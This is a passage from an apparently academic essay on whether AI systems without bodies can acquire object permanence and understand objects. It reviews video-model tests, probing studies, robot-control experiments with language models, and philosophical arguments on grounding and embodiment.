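A more direct test is to look at what the model predicts for the place where a hidden object should be. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, did this with simple scenes of a ball rolling across a textured background. At a certain moment, they removed the strip along the ball's path from the model's input, and V-JEPA 2's predictor had to fill it in. They compared its prediction with the features of two complete videos that differed only inside the strip, one in which the ball rolled on and one in which it vanished.

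Just after the strip disappeared, the model's prediction was closer to the video with the ball in 92% of 60 scenes. About a quarter of a second later, this had fallen to 0%. The same model scored 84% on IntPhys in Xie and Alanwar's own tests.

The model did better with a ball that had stopped before it was hidden, favoring the video with the ball in 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last visible frame would have scored 97% or 98%. When a box closed over the ball and later opened, the model almost never predicted that the ball would be inside. Cosmos predicted a ball in the box only when the box stayed still.

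When Xie and Alanwar also hid most of the rest of the picture, as V-JEPA's training does, one of the three model sizes kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. Even in the original test, a trace of the ball remained in the prediction, but it was too weak to make the prediction resemble the video with the ball more than the one without it.

The model's encoder did contain the missing information. Xie and Alanwar trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from the encoder's features whether a closed box contained a ball. It was right in 91% to 100% of cases for three and a half seconds. When they applied the same probe to the predictor's output, it found the ball in only 2% of scenes half a second after the box closed. The encoder processes all the frames of a clip together, including those from before the box closed, so it didn't have to remember the ball. The predictor had access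 to the same frames but made almost no use of them.

Xie and Alanwar suspect that V-JEPA treats a hidden object as gone partly because of how it was trained. The area around a masked block of the frame stays visible throughout the clip, so the predictor can often fill in the block from what is next to it at the same moment and seldom has to infer what was there earlier. They haven't shown that this is the cause, but the explanation is plausible and does not involve action.

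### Reading a model's internal states

Other researchers have also found that video models contain more information about physical events than their predictions reveal. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed every layer of V-JEPA 2. In the early layers, the probes hardly distinguished possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones, but about a third of the way through the network, their accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95%.

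A physics engine, the part of a video game that works out how things move, records each object's position and speed in a separate entry. Joseph and colleagues found no such entries in V-JEPA 2. They could read the direction a ball was rolling, for instance, from patches all over the picture. So the network may have no particular part that stands for that ball, though the brain may not have one either.

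Video generators contain similar information. Many of them make a video by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran this process backwards on test videos, recorded the generators' internal states and trained probes on them. The best generator reached an average accuracy of 81.27% on single videos from IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.36% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input stayed at 50%, so the higher accuracy must come from the generators' own processing. Yet generators like these produce videos in which objects do impossible things.

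On IntPhys 2, however, Esmati and colleagues found that every model, including V-JEPA 2, scored only between about 55% and 68%, depending on the type of event. Hristov and colleagues got 57.9% from V-JEPA 2 with a similar method. A probe also learns from labeled examples of possible and impossible events, which a surprise test doesn't provide. Its success shows that the information can be extracted from the model with the help of those labels, but not that the model uses it.

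*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports the highest recent figure for IntPhys 2, 78.43%, from a probe on V-JEPA 2 that could follow changes over time. This figure isn't comparable with other IntPhys 2 results. All the scores in the paper's comparison are multiples of 1/51, which suggests only 51 test items. The same probe scored about 18% with a single frame, far below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, so the score must count something stricter than single answers. Among models that researchers have tested by their surprise alone, none had moved clearly away from chance by November 2026, according to *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*.

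Models perform better when they don't have to find the objects first. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, gave small networks the positions and velocities of objects instead of video. The networks learned to predict what happens next without receiving any actions, and information related to permanence became more prominent in their internal states when an object was out of sight. The study was small and bears only on how a model comes to treat objects as lasting, because the researchers had already divided the scene into objects.

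### Teaching permanence with more video

Further training on video helped V-JEPA 2 keep track of a hidden ball, which is evidence against the view that it loses hidden objects because it has never acted. Xie and Alanwar trained its predictor for another 3,000 steps on computer-generated scenes in which a ball goes into a box that later opens. Before this training, the predictor predicted that the ball would be in a moving box in at most 5% of scenes. Afterwards it did so in every scene, and it did not predict a ball in boxes that had never held one. It scored 85% to 97% when the researchers put real video behind the boxes.

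The predictor had learned a rule more than it had learned to track objects. In the rolling-ball test, it kept predicting the ball for more than a second even when later frames showed that the ball was gone, whereas an adult who saw the empty table would stop expecting the ball.

More training on real video helped too. Xie and Alanwar continued training the smallest of the three models on videos of people and robots handling objects, or on funny internet clips, hiding blocks in V-JEPA's usual way in both cases. The model then kept track of a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds after it disappeared, but still lost track of a stationary one.

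They also tried something closer to everyday life, adding a digital coin to the open palm in film of people's hands closing and opening again. In some versions the coin was still there when the hand closed, in others it had disappeared 0.8 seconds earlier, and in others there had never been a coin. When they trained only the predictor, it learned the shortcut that any hand that had held a coin would still have it. When they also trained the encoder, using all three versions, the model told the versions apart in all eight new events from the same collection of film. It was also nearly always right about four events with two people whose hands it had never seen.

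Twelve events are very few, but the result is relevant to the acquisition claim. Closing a hand around an object is one of the first things a baby does with it. The coin was not real, and the model learned what happens next from video of people's hands.

The same experiments are further evidence that IntPhys is a poor measure of permanence. The training with boxes raised the score from 84.2% to 93.3%, but similar training without boxes raised it just as much. Even training on scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in every frame raised it to 88.7%, though such scenes bear little resemblance to a world of lasting objects. The models that had learned about coins in hands scored 27% and 31%, well below chance. They may have lost other expectations while learning about the coins.

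A much larger project had similar success with video generators. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 small programs that each animate thousands of variations on one scene. In one scene, two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and then open. In others, objects roll behind screens, hit barriers or fall when their support is removed. The researchers used 1.5 million of these clips to train a generator to produce the second half of a clip from the first.

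Twenty people then compared its videos with those of 13 other models on 300 test clips, without knowing which model had made which. Zhang and colleagues' model ranked first among the four that continue a video and third overall. Its Elo rating was 1679.5, and the two leading commercial systems were statistically tied at about 1723.6. With that gap, people would prefer a leading system's video about 56% of the time.

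The ranking does not show how often any model got the physics right. The test also favored the trained model, because the 300 clips came from the same 150 programs as its training data. Still, it learned just from watching animations to continue scenes with hidden and colliding objects well enough to compete with commercial systems.

### No action, the wrong data or a poor test

The failures of video models have three main explanations, and more than one could be true. The models may fail because they have never acted. They may have been trained on too little video, the wrong kind of video, or a task that does not reward memory. Or they may have learned more about objects than the tests detect.

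For permanence, the best current evidence supports the second explanation. When Xie and Alanwar changed only the video and the training task, a model that had lost track of the ball in the box began to predict it there. There is also good evidence that the tests are poor. The probes suggest that surprise scores miss information in the models, while the falling ball and the splice suggest that some high scores overstate what the models learned. Neither problem explains the whole gap between the models' near-chance performance on IntPhys 2 and the 96% that people achieve.

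The evidence for the first explanation is weak because none of these studies compared a model that acted with one that only watched. Garrido et al. and Su et al. suggest trying this next. The explanation may still hold for collisions and solidity, on which V-JEPA made no significant gain.

An experiment that could separate the explanations would start by giving five copies of the same untrained network the same amount of experience in a simulated house full of cups, boxes and drawers.

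| Copy | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| 1 | Video of people going about their day |
| 2 | Video with many examples of hiding, containers and collisions |
| 3 | Its own handling of things, with a record of its movements |
| 4 | The video from copy 3, without the movements |
| 5 | The video from copy 3, with the movements |

The test would need new objects in scenes made with different software. It would have to measure the prediction where the hidden object should be, and include cases like the falling ball, where the same movement is possible in one scene and impossible in another. Networks trained on a world where objects don't last should fail it. Otherwise it would have the same flaw as IntPhys.

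If copy 1 passed, much of the apparent failure would be due to the earlier tests. If copy 1 failed and copy 2 passed, the problem would be the choice of video. If copies 3 and 4 passed but copy 2 failed, acting would have helped by producing better views, which any learner could then learn from. If copies 3 and 5 passed but copy 4 failed, the learner would need to know which movements were made.

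The strongest support for the acquisition claim would be copy 3 passing and copy 5 failing. With programs like these, that can't happen if both copies receive the same data in the same order and adjust their settings in the same way, because they will end up as identical networks. A defender of the claim could still say that copy 5 depends on a history of action, but that history would belong to another agent.

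## Language models' knowledge of objects and its use in controlling bodies

Language models learn about objects mainly from what people have written. People write a great deal about filling, washing and dropping cups, but they rarely write that a cup still exists when it is behind a book. Current models also learn from pictures. In 2026, some of them became good enough at controlling robots for researchers to test how much this knowledge helps when a model has to pick something up.

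### How models rate and sort objects

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues had language models rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used to rate them. Some scales, such as pleasantness, had little to do with the body. Others measured how much people experience a thing through a sense, such as touch or smell, or by acting with a part of the body, such as the hand, mouth or foot. A cup, for example, should score high for the hand and mouth and low for the foot. The human ratings came from 829 people for one set of scales and 3,500 for the other.

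The models agreed with people most on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory scales, and least on scales about action. Models that had also learned from images agreed with people more on scales related to vision.

An enactivist would expect this order, but it isn't strong evidence for the acquisition claim. The images improved agreement about vision even though the models had done nothing to produce them, so part of the gap came from a missing kind of data. The results don't show whether recordings of movement would do the same for the action scales. The ratings also describe how people typically experience an object. D.C., the man born without arms, recognizes hammers but might rate them quite differently from other people.

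Changde Du and colleagues, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in the same year, found a closer match using a different task. They gave models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. With a cup, a saucer and a spider, most people would pick the spider. The researchers collected 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects, which is less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets. They then looked for a short list of numbers for each object that would predict the choices. If xᵢ is the list for object i, the probability that i and j go together, leaving k as the odd one out, is

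exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

The product xᵢ·xⱼ is large when objects i and j score high on the same dimensions. Lists of 66 numbers, one for each dimension, predicted the choices well. Many of the dimensions had an obvious meaning, such as being an animal or being food, and they resembled the dimensions behind people's choices. The lists also matched patterns of activity in parts of the human visual cortex that respond to bodies, places and faces.

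This is good evidence that a system can learn how people sort *kinds* of things without handling any of them. It is much weaker evidence about objecthood, because every name or picture in the test already picked out one object. A model could sort cups with saucers perfectly and still be unable to predict where a particular cup goes when someone slides it behind a book. Both studies also used models that are now old, so newer models may not show the same weak agreement about action.

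### A toy penguin out of view

In 2024, Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues connected language models to a simulated body in the Animal-AI Environment. The models received images and chose how to move, with no extra training. The tasks included judging distances, following food that had gone out of sight and using tools. The models completed some of the tasks, but children did better.

Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, had a language model control a small physical robot with wheels and a camera. Before each move, GPT-5.1 received all the camera images so far and its own earlier notes. It could drive forward, reverse or turn. Its task was to find and touch a plush penguin, and it succeeded in four of five runs. In the other run, the robot got stuck against a table leg, which it had no touch sensor to detect.

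In one run, the robot drove so far forward that the penguin, which had been slightly to the left, disappeared from the picture. GPT-5.1 inferred in its notes that the penguin must now be off to the left, and the robot turned 25 degrees and found it. This is a modest form of object permanence. The model had to work out how its own movement had changed the view, a relation that O'Regan and Noë would count as a sensorimotor contingency. It didn't need to remember the penguin, since the earlier images were still in its input.

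Then the penguin went out of view again, and this time GPT-5.1 did not turn far enough to bring it back. A second plush penguin stood further away, near a red cabinet on the right. GPT-5.1 drove towards this one as if it were the target, although it had just concluded that the penguin was on the left. Spinelli and Martins suggest that it may have given up on the first penguin, or may never have detected the second one in the earlier, blurrier image. Whatever the cause, it did not use the first penguin's position to rule out the second. Le Hir and colleagues' program had the same trouble with identical shapes. Strawson would say that a perceiver who cannot tell one penguin from another by where it has been has not yet picked out a particular penguin.

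When the task was to knock the penguin over, GPT-5.1 succeeded in two of five runs. In one of those, the robot hit the penguin, reversed to see whether it had fallen, found it still upright and hit it again. In two other runs the model never found the penguin, and in the fifth it found the penguin but didn't knock it over.

Spinelli and Martins present the results as a challenge to the view that this kind of intelligence needs a body. If GPT-5.1 had learned only from text and still images, as they say, its search for the missing penguin would count against the acquisition claim, at least for simple cases. But they do not show that its training was limited in this way, and ten runs with one toy are a small sample.

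### Moving a gripper by numbers

Earlier robots used language models mostly for planning. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps and other software moved the robot. The next year, Google trained a language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could output the gripper's positions itself. Many specialized robot models now work this way. They learn from recordings of other agents' actions, which makes them passive learners with action data.

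GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can give the positions without that extra training. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 attempts at each. At every turn, the model received three camera views and the position of each arm, but no depth measurements. It replied with numbers for where a gripper should go next, and software with no learned skills calculated the joint movements.

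Astra completed 22.48% of its attempts on average, more than any of the 40 specialized robot models on the public ranking, the best of which completed 19.34%. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, completed 0.88% with the same software. Astra had some help from instructions that explained each task and how it was scored, which the robot models had not received.

The average hides very different results on individual tasks.

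| Task | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Best specialized model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60.0 | 0.7 |
| Stack blocks as a sentence describes | 40.0 | 2.7 |
| Sort objects by a description | 30.0 | 0.7 |
| Build a tower | 2.0 | 78.7 |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0.0 | 59.3 |
| Take the tile that matches an opponent's | 0.0 | 90.0 |

In one attempt at the tile task, Astra picked out the right tile, but it never completed the task. While building a tower, it knocked over the stacked blocks as it reached for the next one. Many of its errors were in the height, angle or timing of a movement. These errors are a little like those in optic ataxia, in which people can say where an object is but reach to the wrong place. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether Astra lacked knowledge of contact and force or could not see well enough through the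 cameras.

Noë could reply, as he does about optic ataxia, that Astra's clumsiness with a gripper does not show that it lacks the knowledge that seeing requires. But an enactivist who accepts this reply cannot cite that clumsiness as evidence that a system needs a body to perceive objects.

In other tests, too, these models were better at choosing what to do than at doing it. In July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports a 48% success rate on some of the same simulated tasks when Astra worked with a specialized robot model. When Astra controlled a robot hand directly, it had difficulty coordinating the contacts between the fingers and an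 object.

Progress since then has been quick. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that the success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model was the first to tie a knot in a rope and to unfold a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 earlier attempts. It also improved at finding a hidden marker pen and at pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. The towel task resembles a test psychologists give babies, who have to pull a cloth to get the toy resting on it.

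### A humanoid with a dishwasher

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test of language models on ten tasks, using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, a model had five practice attempts, each in a different room, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten attempts in new rooms.

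GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model also walked to its goal every time without disturbing any packages. These four tasks seem to account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, leaving about 21 successes in 60 attempts at the other six tasks.

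The models did worst on two household jobs. Together they put five dishes in a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model ended with any laundry in the washing machine. A piano key stays in place and moves in only one direction, while a shirt changes shape whenever anything touches it, so a model can do well on the piano while knowing rather little about how freely moving objects behave. This makes 61% a poor measure of its grasp of objects in general.

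The result is weaker evidence against the acquisition claim because the model practiced acting in the simulation before the test and could write down what it had learned. But this practice did not change the network, and five attempts are very few compared with the months a baby spends handling things, so most of what the models know about pianos and dishes must have come from their earlier training.

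### Mirrored cameras and reversed controls

Zhang and colleagues also changed how Astra's movements affected what it received from the cameras. These changes closely resemble the effect of the goggles that swap left and right, which feature in the dispute over the sensorimotor account. They tested each change once on each of eight arrangements of objects in which Astra could already pick up the right one, without explaining the change to Astra.

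Astra succeeded in all eight cases with the images upside down and in six with left and right swapped. It succeeded in four when the researchers reversed the directions of its commands, and in three when they shifted each movement by about 10 centimetres at random. In one run with left and right swapped in the images, it began with one arm, recorded in its notes that the scissors were next to the other arm, and then switched to that arm.

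These runs suggest that a language model can adjust to unfamiliar sensorimotor contingencies within a few minutes and without changes to its network, but the evidence is thin. After each movement, the software gave Astra the gripper's distance from its target, so Astra did not have to judge this from the images. When the researchers reversed the commands, the limits listed in Astra's instructions also changed, which was a clue to the reversal. Astra may also have succeeded in some runs simply by trying again.

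Astra used feedback from its own actions to make these corrections, which supports the practical claim. Nobody tested whether it could have used a recording of another robot making the same mistakes and recovering. In a separate experiment, giving Astra a single example of the task with the objects arranged differently lowered its success rate from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was a written description. Astra may have copied positions that did not fit the new arrangement. This is evidence against the usefulness of one borrowed example, but the experiment did not test what a system could learn from thousands of them.

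### What the models had done before

If a system that had only read and watched could pick up unfamiliar objects the first time it controlled an arm, that would be a strong argument against the acquisition claim. Astra may not be such a system. Zhang and colleagues did not train it on robot tasks for their evaluation, but OpenAI may have done so earlier. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company had a robotics team until November 2026, when it moved the researchers to other teams.

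Astra also has a kind of experience that earlier language models lacked. OpenAI promotes it as a system that can operate a computer, and companies commonly train such models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success. A model that drags a window over a file and later uncovers the file has experienced something like the example of the cup and the book, through its own actions but without touching anything. A defender of the acquisition claim could say that Astra learned this way that things persist.

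This defence would make the claim considerably weaker than Piaget's. If clicking and dragging are enough, an agent can come to understand objects without a body in any ordinary sense, and without grasping, pushing or walking around anything. The results are fairly strong evidence against the view that a system must have lived in a body like ours before it can deal with cups and blocks, but they do not show that a system could do so with no history of action at all.

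They bear even less on the constitutive claim. A model that can direct a gripper to a cup can act on the cup, which is all the claim requires. A critic might point out that the same network answers questions about cups when no robot is connected, and that connecting one does not seem to add to what it understands. But a defender can treat the unconnected model like the paralysed adult.

### Planning with a model that learned from video

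Researchers know much more exactly what V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, learned from. In 2025, Mahmoud Assran and colleagues described training it in two stages. The first was V-JEPA's usual training, on more than a million hours of internet video. In the second, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms, most of them steered by people. The predictor received each frame's features and the arm's position and next movement, and learned to predict the next frame's features.

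To use it, the researchers gave a robot arm a picture of the result they wanted. The program then repeated these steps:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into features.
2. The program proposes many short sequences of arm movements at random.
3. The predictor estimates the features that each sequence would lead to.
4. The program keeps the sequences whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal picture, proposes new ones similar to them and tests those.
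5. The arm makes the first movement of the best sequence, and the process starts again.

Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The arms always reached the position in the goal picture. They grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. They picked up and moved a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%, but for this task the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages. Each figure comes from only a few attempts, which is probably why the success rate was higher for moving the cup than for merely grasping it.

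Neither stage included any action by the system itself. People had steered the arms, and V-JEPA 2 learned from the recordings, so this is a fairly clean case of passive learning that led to successful action on real things. It counts against the acquisition claim, but only for the object understanding these tasks require, which is limited because the cup was always in plain sight. V-JEPA 2's original predictor soon lost track of a hidden ball, and an arm that can lift a cup from an open table might also fail if the cup were behind a book.

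In the second stage, a small amount of robot data was enough to teach the model the connection between the arm's commands and their results, which it could not learn from internet video.

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) improved the first stage. The original model was trained to predict features only for the hidden patches, which did little to preserve local detail in the features of the visible ones. V-JEPA 2.1 is trained to predict both. Its features follow the outlines of objects more closely, and simple programs that use them to estimate depth make about half the error. Mur-Labadia and colleagues also report a 20% improvement in how often real robot arms grasped objects, which they attribute to the better features. If they are right, the robot became better at grasping because its vision system had learned more from watching.

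### Predicting the arm and predicting the object

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well world models predict the effects of particular actions. The researchers recorded robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. They gave a world model the first image of a recording and the complete list of recorded movements, had it generate the rest of the video, and compared that video with the real one.

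One score measures whether the arm or hand and the object are in the right place in the generated video. A program takes visual features of either one from the real video, looks for matching features in the generated video, and gives a high score, up to 100, if it finds a confident match close to the right place. In the first 30 seconds of videos of one robot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. All seven models scored higher for the arm or hand than for the object, with every kind of body.

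Some of this gap is unsurprising. The list of movements specifies almost directly where the arm will be, but the fruit moves only if the gripper closes on it, and that can depend on a few millimetres that the first image does not show. The models also saw no image after the first, so one early mistake could make everything after it wrong. Blurring the object or changing its appearance could also lower its score, even if it was in roughly the right place. Duan and colleagues did not test people on the same task.

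Still, some of the errors concern what an agent needs to know about objects. In one example, the real gripper missed the fruit, but the gripper in the generated video picked it up. In another, the arm moved almost correctly, but a drawer that should have been closed stayed open. Over complete videos of about two minutes, GE-Sim 2.0, the best of the models on that robot, scored 73.5 for position but only 60.3 for whether each attempt had the right physical outcome.

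The results show that current models learn less about objects than about arms from recordings that include actions. An enactivist might attribute these errors to the models' never having touched a piece of fruit. But no model in the comparison had learned from its own actions, so the results leave open whether acting would help.

The imaginary grasps may have a simpler cause, similar to the problem with the waiters who lift only loose cups. If most recorded grasps succeed, a model can learn that a closing gripper always picks something up. Duan and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding about 30 hours of recordings of one robot in which roughly a fifth of the actions failed or went badly. About two fifths of the actions in the test videos failed. A robot that learned from its own clumsy attempts would collect failures without anyone planning for them, which gives some support to the practical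 claim. Other learners could use those failures too if someone recorded them.

### Separate skills or one understanding

These results also bear on Rutar and colleagues' complaint that AI benchmarks test object skills separately and miss failures of integration. One benchmark might test whether a system can outline the cup, another whether its prediction error rises when the cup vanishes, and a third whether it can label the handle as graspable. A system could do well on all three and still be unable to reach behind the book for the handle, because its predictions about the hidden cup never influence its movements.

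This is a fair description of much of the evidence about video models. V-JEPA 2's encoder contained the information that a ball was in a closed box, but its predictor made almost no use of it. The description also fits the gap between arm and object in WorldOracle. But Rutar and colleagues' survey predates the recent robot tests, which require several skills at once. To find a hidden marker pen, a robot has to separate the pen from whatever covers it, act as if the pen were still there and move the cover in a suitable way. GPT-5.1 combined similar skills in one run when it worked out which way to turn to find the missing penguin, and in another when it hit the penguin and backed away to see whether the penguin had fallen.

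So the claim that AI systems have *only* separate skills is no longer plausible. A better criticism is that they combine these skills unreliably, as when Astra picked the right tile but could not take it, or knocked over a tower it was trying to build. The comparison with optic ataxia suggests that some of these errors may result more from poor control of movement than from a poor understanding of objects. Williams also reports that Astra paused for seconds before each movement, a delay that would make it hard for anyone to catch a falling cup.

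Robot benchmarks have the opposite weakness from the ones Rutar and colleagues criticize. They require a robot to combine several abilities, but a single success rate does not show which one failed. A robot that leaves the dish on the table may have failed to see where the dish's edge was, lost track of the dish behind its own hand, or known exactly where the dish was and let it slip.

A more informative test would use objects that are hard to keep track of but require only easy movements. A researcher could put a toy under one of two identical cups, slide the cups past each other behind a screen and ask the robot to touch the cup with the toy under it. The task requires hardly any dexterity, so a robot that touched blocks reliably but chose the wrong cup would have failed to keep track of a particular object. GPT-5.1 faced an accidental version of this test when there was a second penguin,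 and it drove to the wrong penguin.

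## Whether a system without a body can understand objects

Suppose a robot passed that test by touching the right cup every time, however the researcher shuffled the cups. Some philosophers would still deny that it understood cups. Others would say that even a system with no arm or camera could understand them. They disagree partly about what "understand" means.

### Three senses of understanding

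In the weakest sense, a system understands cups if it reliably predicts what they will do and can use them successfully. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, calls this the "doing" side of understanding and distinguishes two versions of Alan Turing's test for it. In Turing's version, a machine has to converse so well that nobody can tell it from a person. In the harder version, it must also be a robot that can do what people can do, and its words must fit its physical abilities. A machine that talks sensibly about cups but drops them could pass the first test and fail the second.

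One good answer does not show that a system is reliable. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe language models that correctly defined a rhyme scheme but then failed to apply it, making mistakes that no person who could define it would make.

A more demanding sense of understanding requires the system to have an internal model with the right structure. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, hold that to understand something is to grasp how its aspects connect. They think a language model has a concept when one internal state links the many ways a thing can appear. In their view, it understands the state of the world when it connects such concepts into facts and keeps track of changes, and it grasps a principle when it stops relying on memorized facts and finds a compact rule that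 connects them.

For example, researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The model therefore used the pattern and treated many appearances of the bridge as one thing, which is part of understanding an object. But because there is only one Golden Gate Bridge and it doesn't move, the finding does not show that a model could keep track of one cup among identical cups.

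A network trained on the board game Othello comes closer. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, the network learned only to predict legal moves from written lists of earlier moves. Researchers could read the whole board from its internal states, and when they altered this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. A disc placed early in the game stays on the board and may change color several times, so the network kept track of discs that later entries in the list didn't mention. Othello discs never move, though, so it could identify each one by its square.

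Another network, trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, predicted the next turn almost perfectly but did badly after unlikely detours. When researchers reconstructed a street map from its predictions, they found many impossible streets. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore distinguish two senses of "world model". In the weak sense, researchers can read the state of the world from the system. In the strong sense, the model is also coherent, the system uses it, and it works in new situations. They attribute much of the difference between the Othello and taxi networks to the training data, since random Othello games cover the possible positions more widely than sensible taxi rides cover a city.

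In the most demanding sense of understanding, objects have to matter to the system itself. A weather program can predict a flood without having anything to lose from one. Enactivists hold that things matter to an organism because it is autonomous, meaning that its organisation maintains itself. Harnad emphasizes feeling instead, because it feels like something to understand that the cat is on the mat. An organism may be autonomous without feeling, since a bacterium can do well or badly but, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing. Harnad admits that nobody knows why a robot that could do everything people do would also need feelings.

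### Grounding and embodiment

The best-known objection to understanding without a body began as a problem about how words get their meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) compared a system that connects symbols only to other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more words to look up. The system can avoid this only if some of its symbols are grounded, or connected to the things they are about.

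*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarizes his solution. The senses produce "iconic" representations, which are copies of the sensory input, and the system reduces these to "categorical" representations, which keep only what it needs to identify a kind of thing. Categorical representations ground a basic set of symbols, and the system gets further symbols by combining those. For example, someone who can pick out cups and lids by sight can learn from words alone what a lidded cup is.

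So far, this requires sensing but not acting. A motionless camera system that learned to tell cups from bowls would seem to have grounded the word "cup". In later work, Harnad requires more. He says that language models lack direct *sensorimotor* grounding, and that their indirect grounding through words is parasitic on people's direct grounding. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that these models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, because the text they learn from already has meaning for the people who wrote it.

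In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) replies that people borrow meaning in this way too. Someone who has never met Barack Obama can think about him because other people's use of the name is connected to him. If language models can think at all, they could refer to Obama or to water in the same way. This is a good reply about reference, but objecthood requires more, since a person can refer to a stranger's cup from hearsay without being able to recognize it or keep track of it when it moves behind a book.

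In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) distinguish grounding, a consistent connection between symbols and a reality outside them, from embodiment, which is presence in physical space. They define intelligence as consisting of motivation, prediction, a grasp of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding and that the other three need an environment with consistent rules, which can be digital.

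They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on their definitions. They allow that physical intuition may require a body, but answer that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. That is a reasonable defence of a system that writes software, but it leaves open whether the system understands objects such as cups.

### The argument from action

The sensorimotor argument against disembodied AI combines the constitutive claim with the acquisition claim:

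1. Understanding an object requires grasping how it would respond to one's own actions.
2. Only a system that has acted can have that grasp.
3. This system has never acted.
4. Therefore, this system does not understand objects.

Chalmers argues against a broader version of the opening premise, that *all* thinking requires the capacity to sense or act. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything but can prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He finds such a being conceivable, and he treats what is conceivable as possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. A discovery that all thinking partly consists in bodily action would be such a reason, but he finds little support for that idea. He thinks a pure thinker could even have the general concept of an object.

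An enactivist can accept this, because prime numbers are not physical objects like cups. Chalmers also concedes that a pure thinker would probably lack a full concept of space, could not fully grasp bodily actions such as walking, and could not think of a perceived thing as "this" or "that". An agent that takes the cup behind the book to be the same cup as before seems to need to think of the cup as being somewhere and to single it out. So the argument does little to challenge the premise about objects. But a camera might supply much of what the pure thinker lacks, so these concessions support the need for senses better than the need for action.

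The Moon is a more direct counterexample. People took it to be one lasting thing long before anyone could reach it, and nothing they did affected it. A defender can reply that their view of the Moon changed whenever they turned their heads. This reply saves the premise by weakening it to the requirement O'Regan and Noë settled on, knowledge of how movement would change what one senses.

The hardest premise to defend is that only a system that has acted can have this knowledge. V-JEPA 2 could lift cups after learning from video and from recordings of other robot arms. Chalmers adds that researchers found nearly the same arrangement of action representations in language models and in models that control bodies. Brief training was enough to adapt the language model's representations for use in a body. He concludes that a text-only model's knowledge about actions is not far from an embodied model's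 know-how.

*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024) gives the main reply. A living thing's model of the world has to capture and control the sensory results of its own actions, whereas generative AI learns passively. Living things can intervene on the world and so constantly test their best models, which Pezzulo and colleagues consider essential to genuine understanding. But recordings of other agents' interventions can also expose a model's mistakes, so this argument better supports the claim that intervening is useful in practice than the stronger claim that it is essential.

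Pezzulo was more cautious two years later, writing with other colleagues. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether mainly passive training will reach a fundamental limit. They also acknowledge that active and passive learning may arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space.

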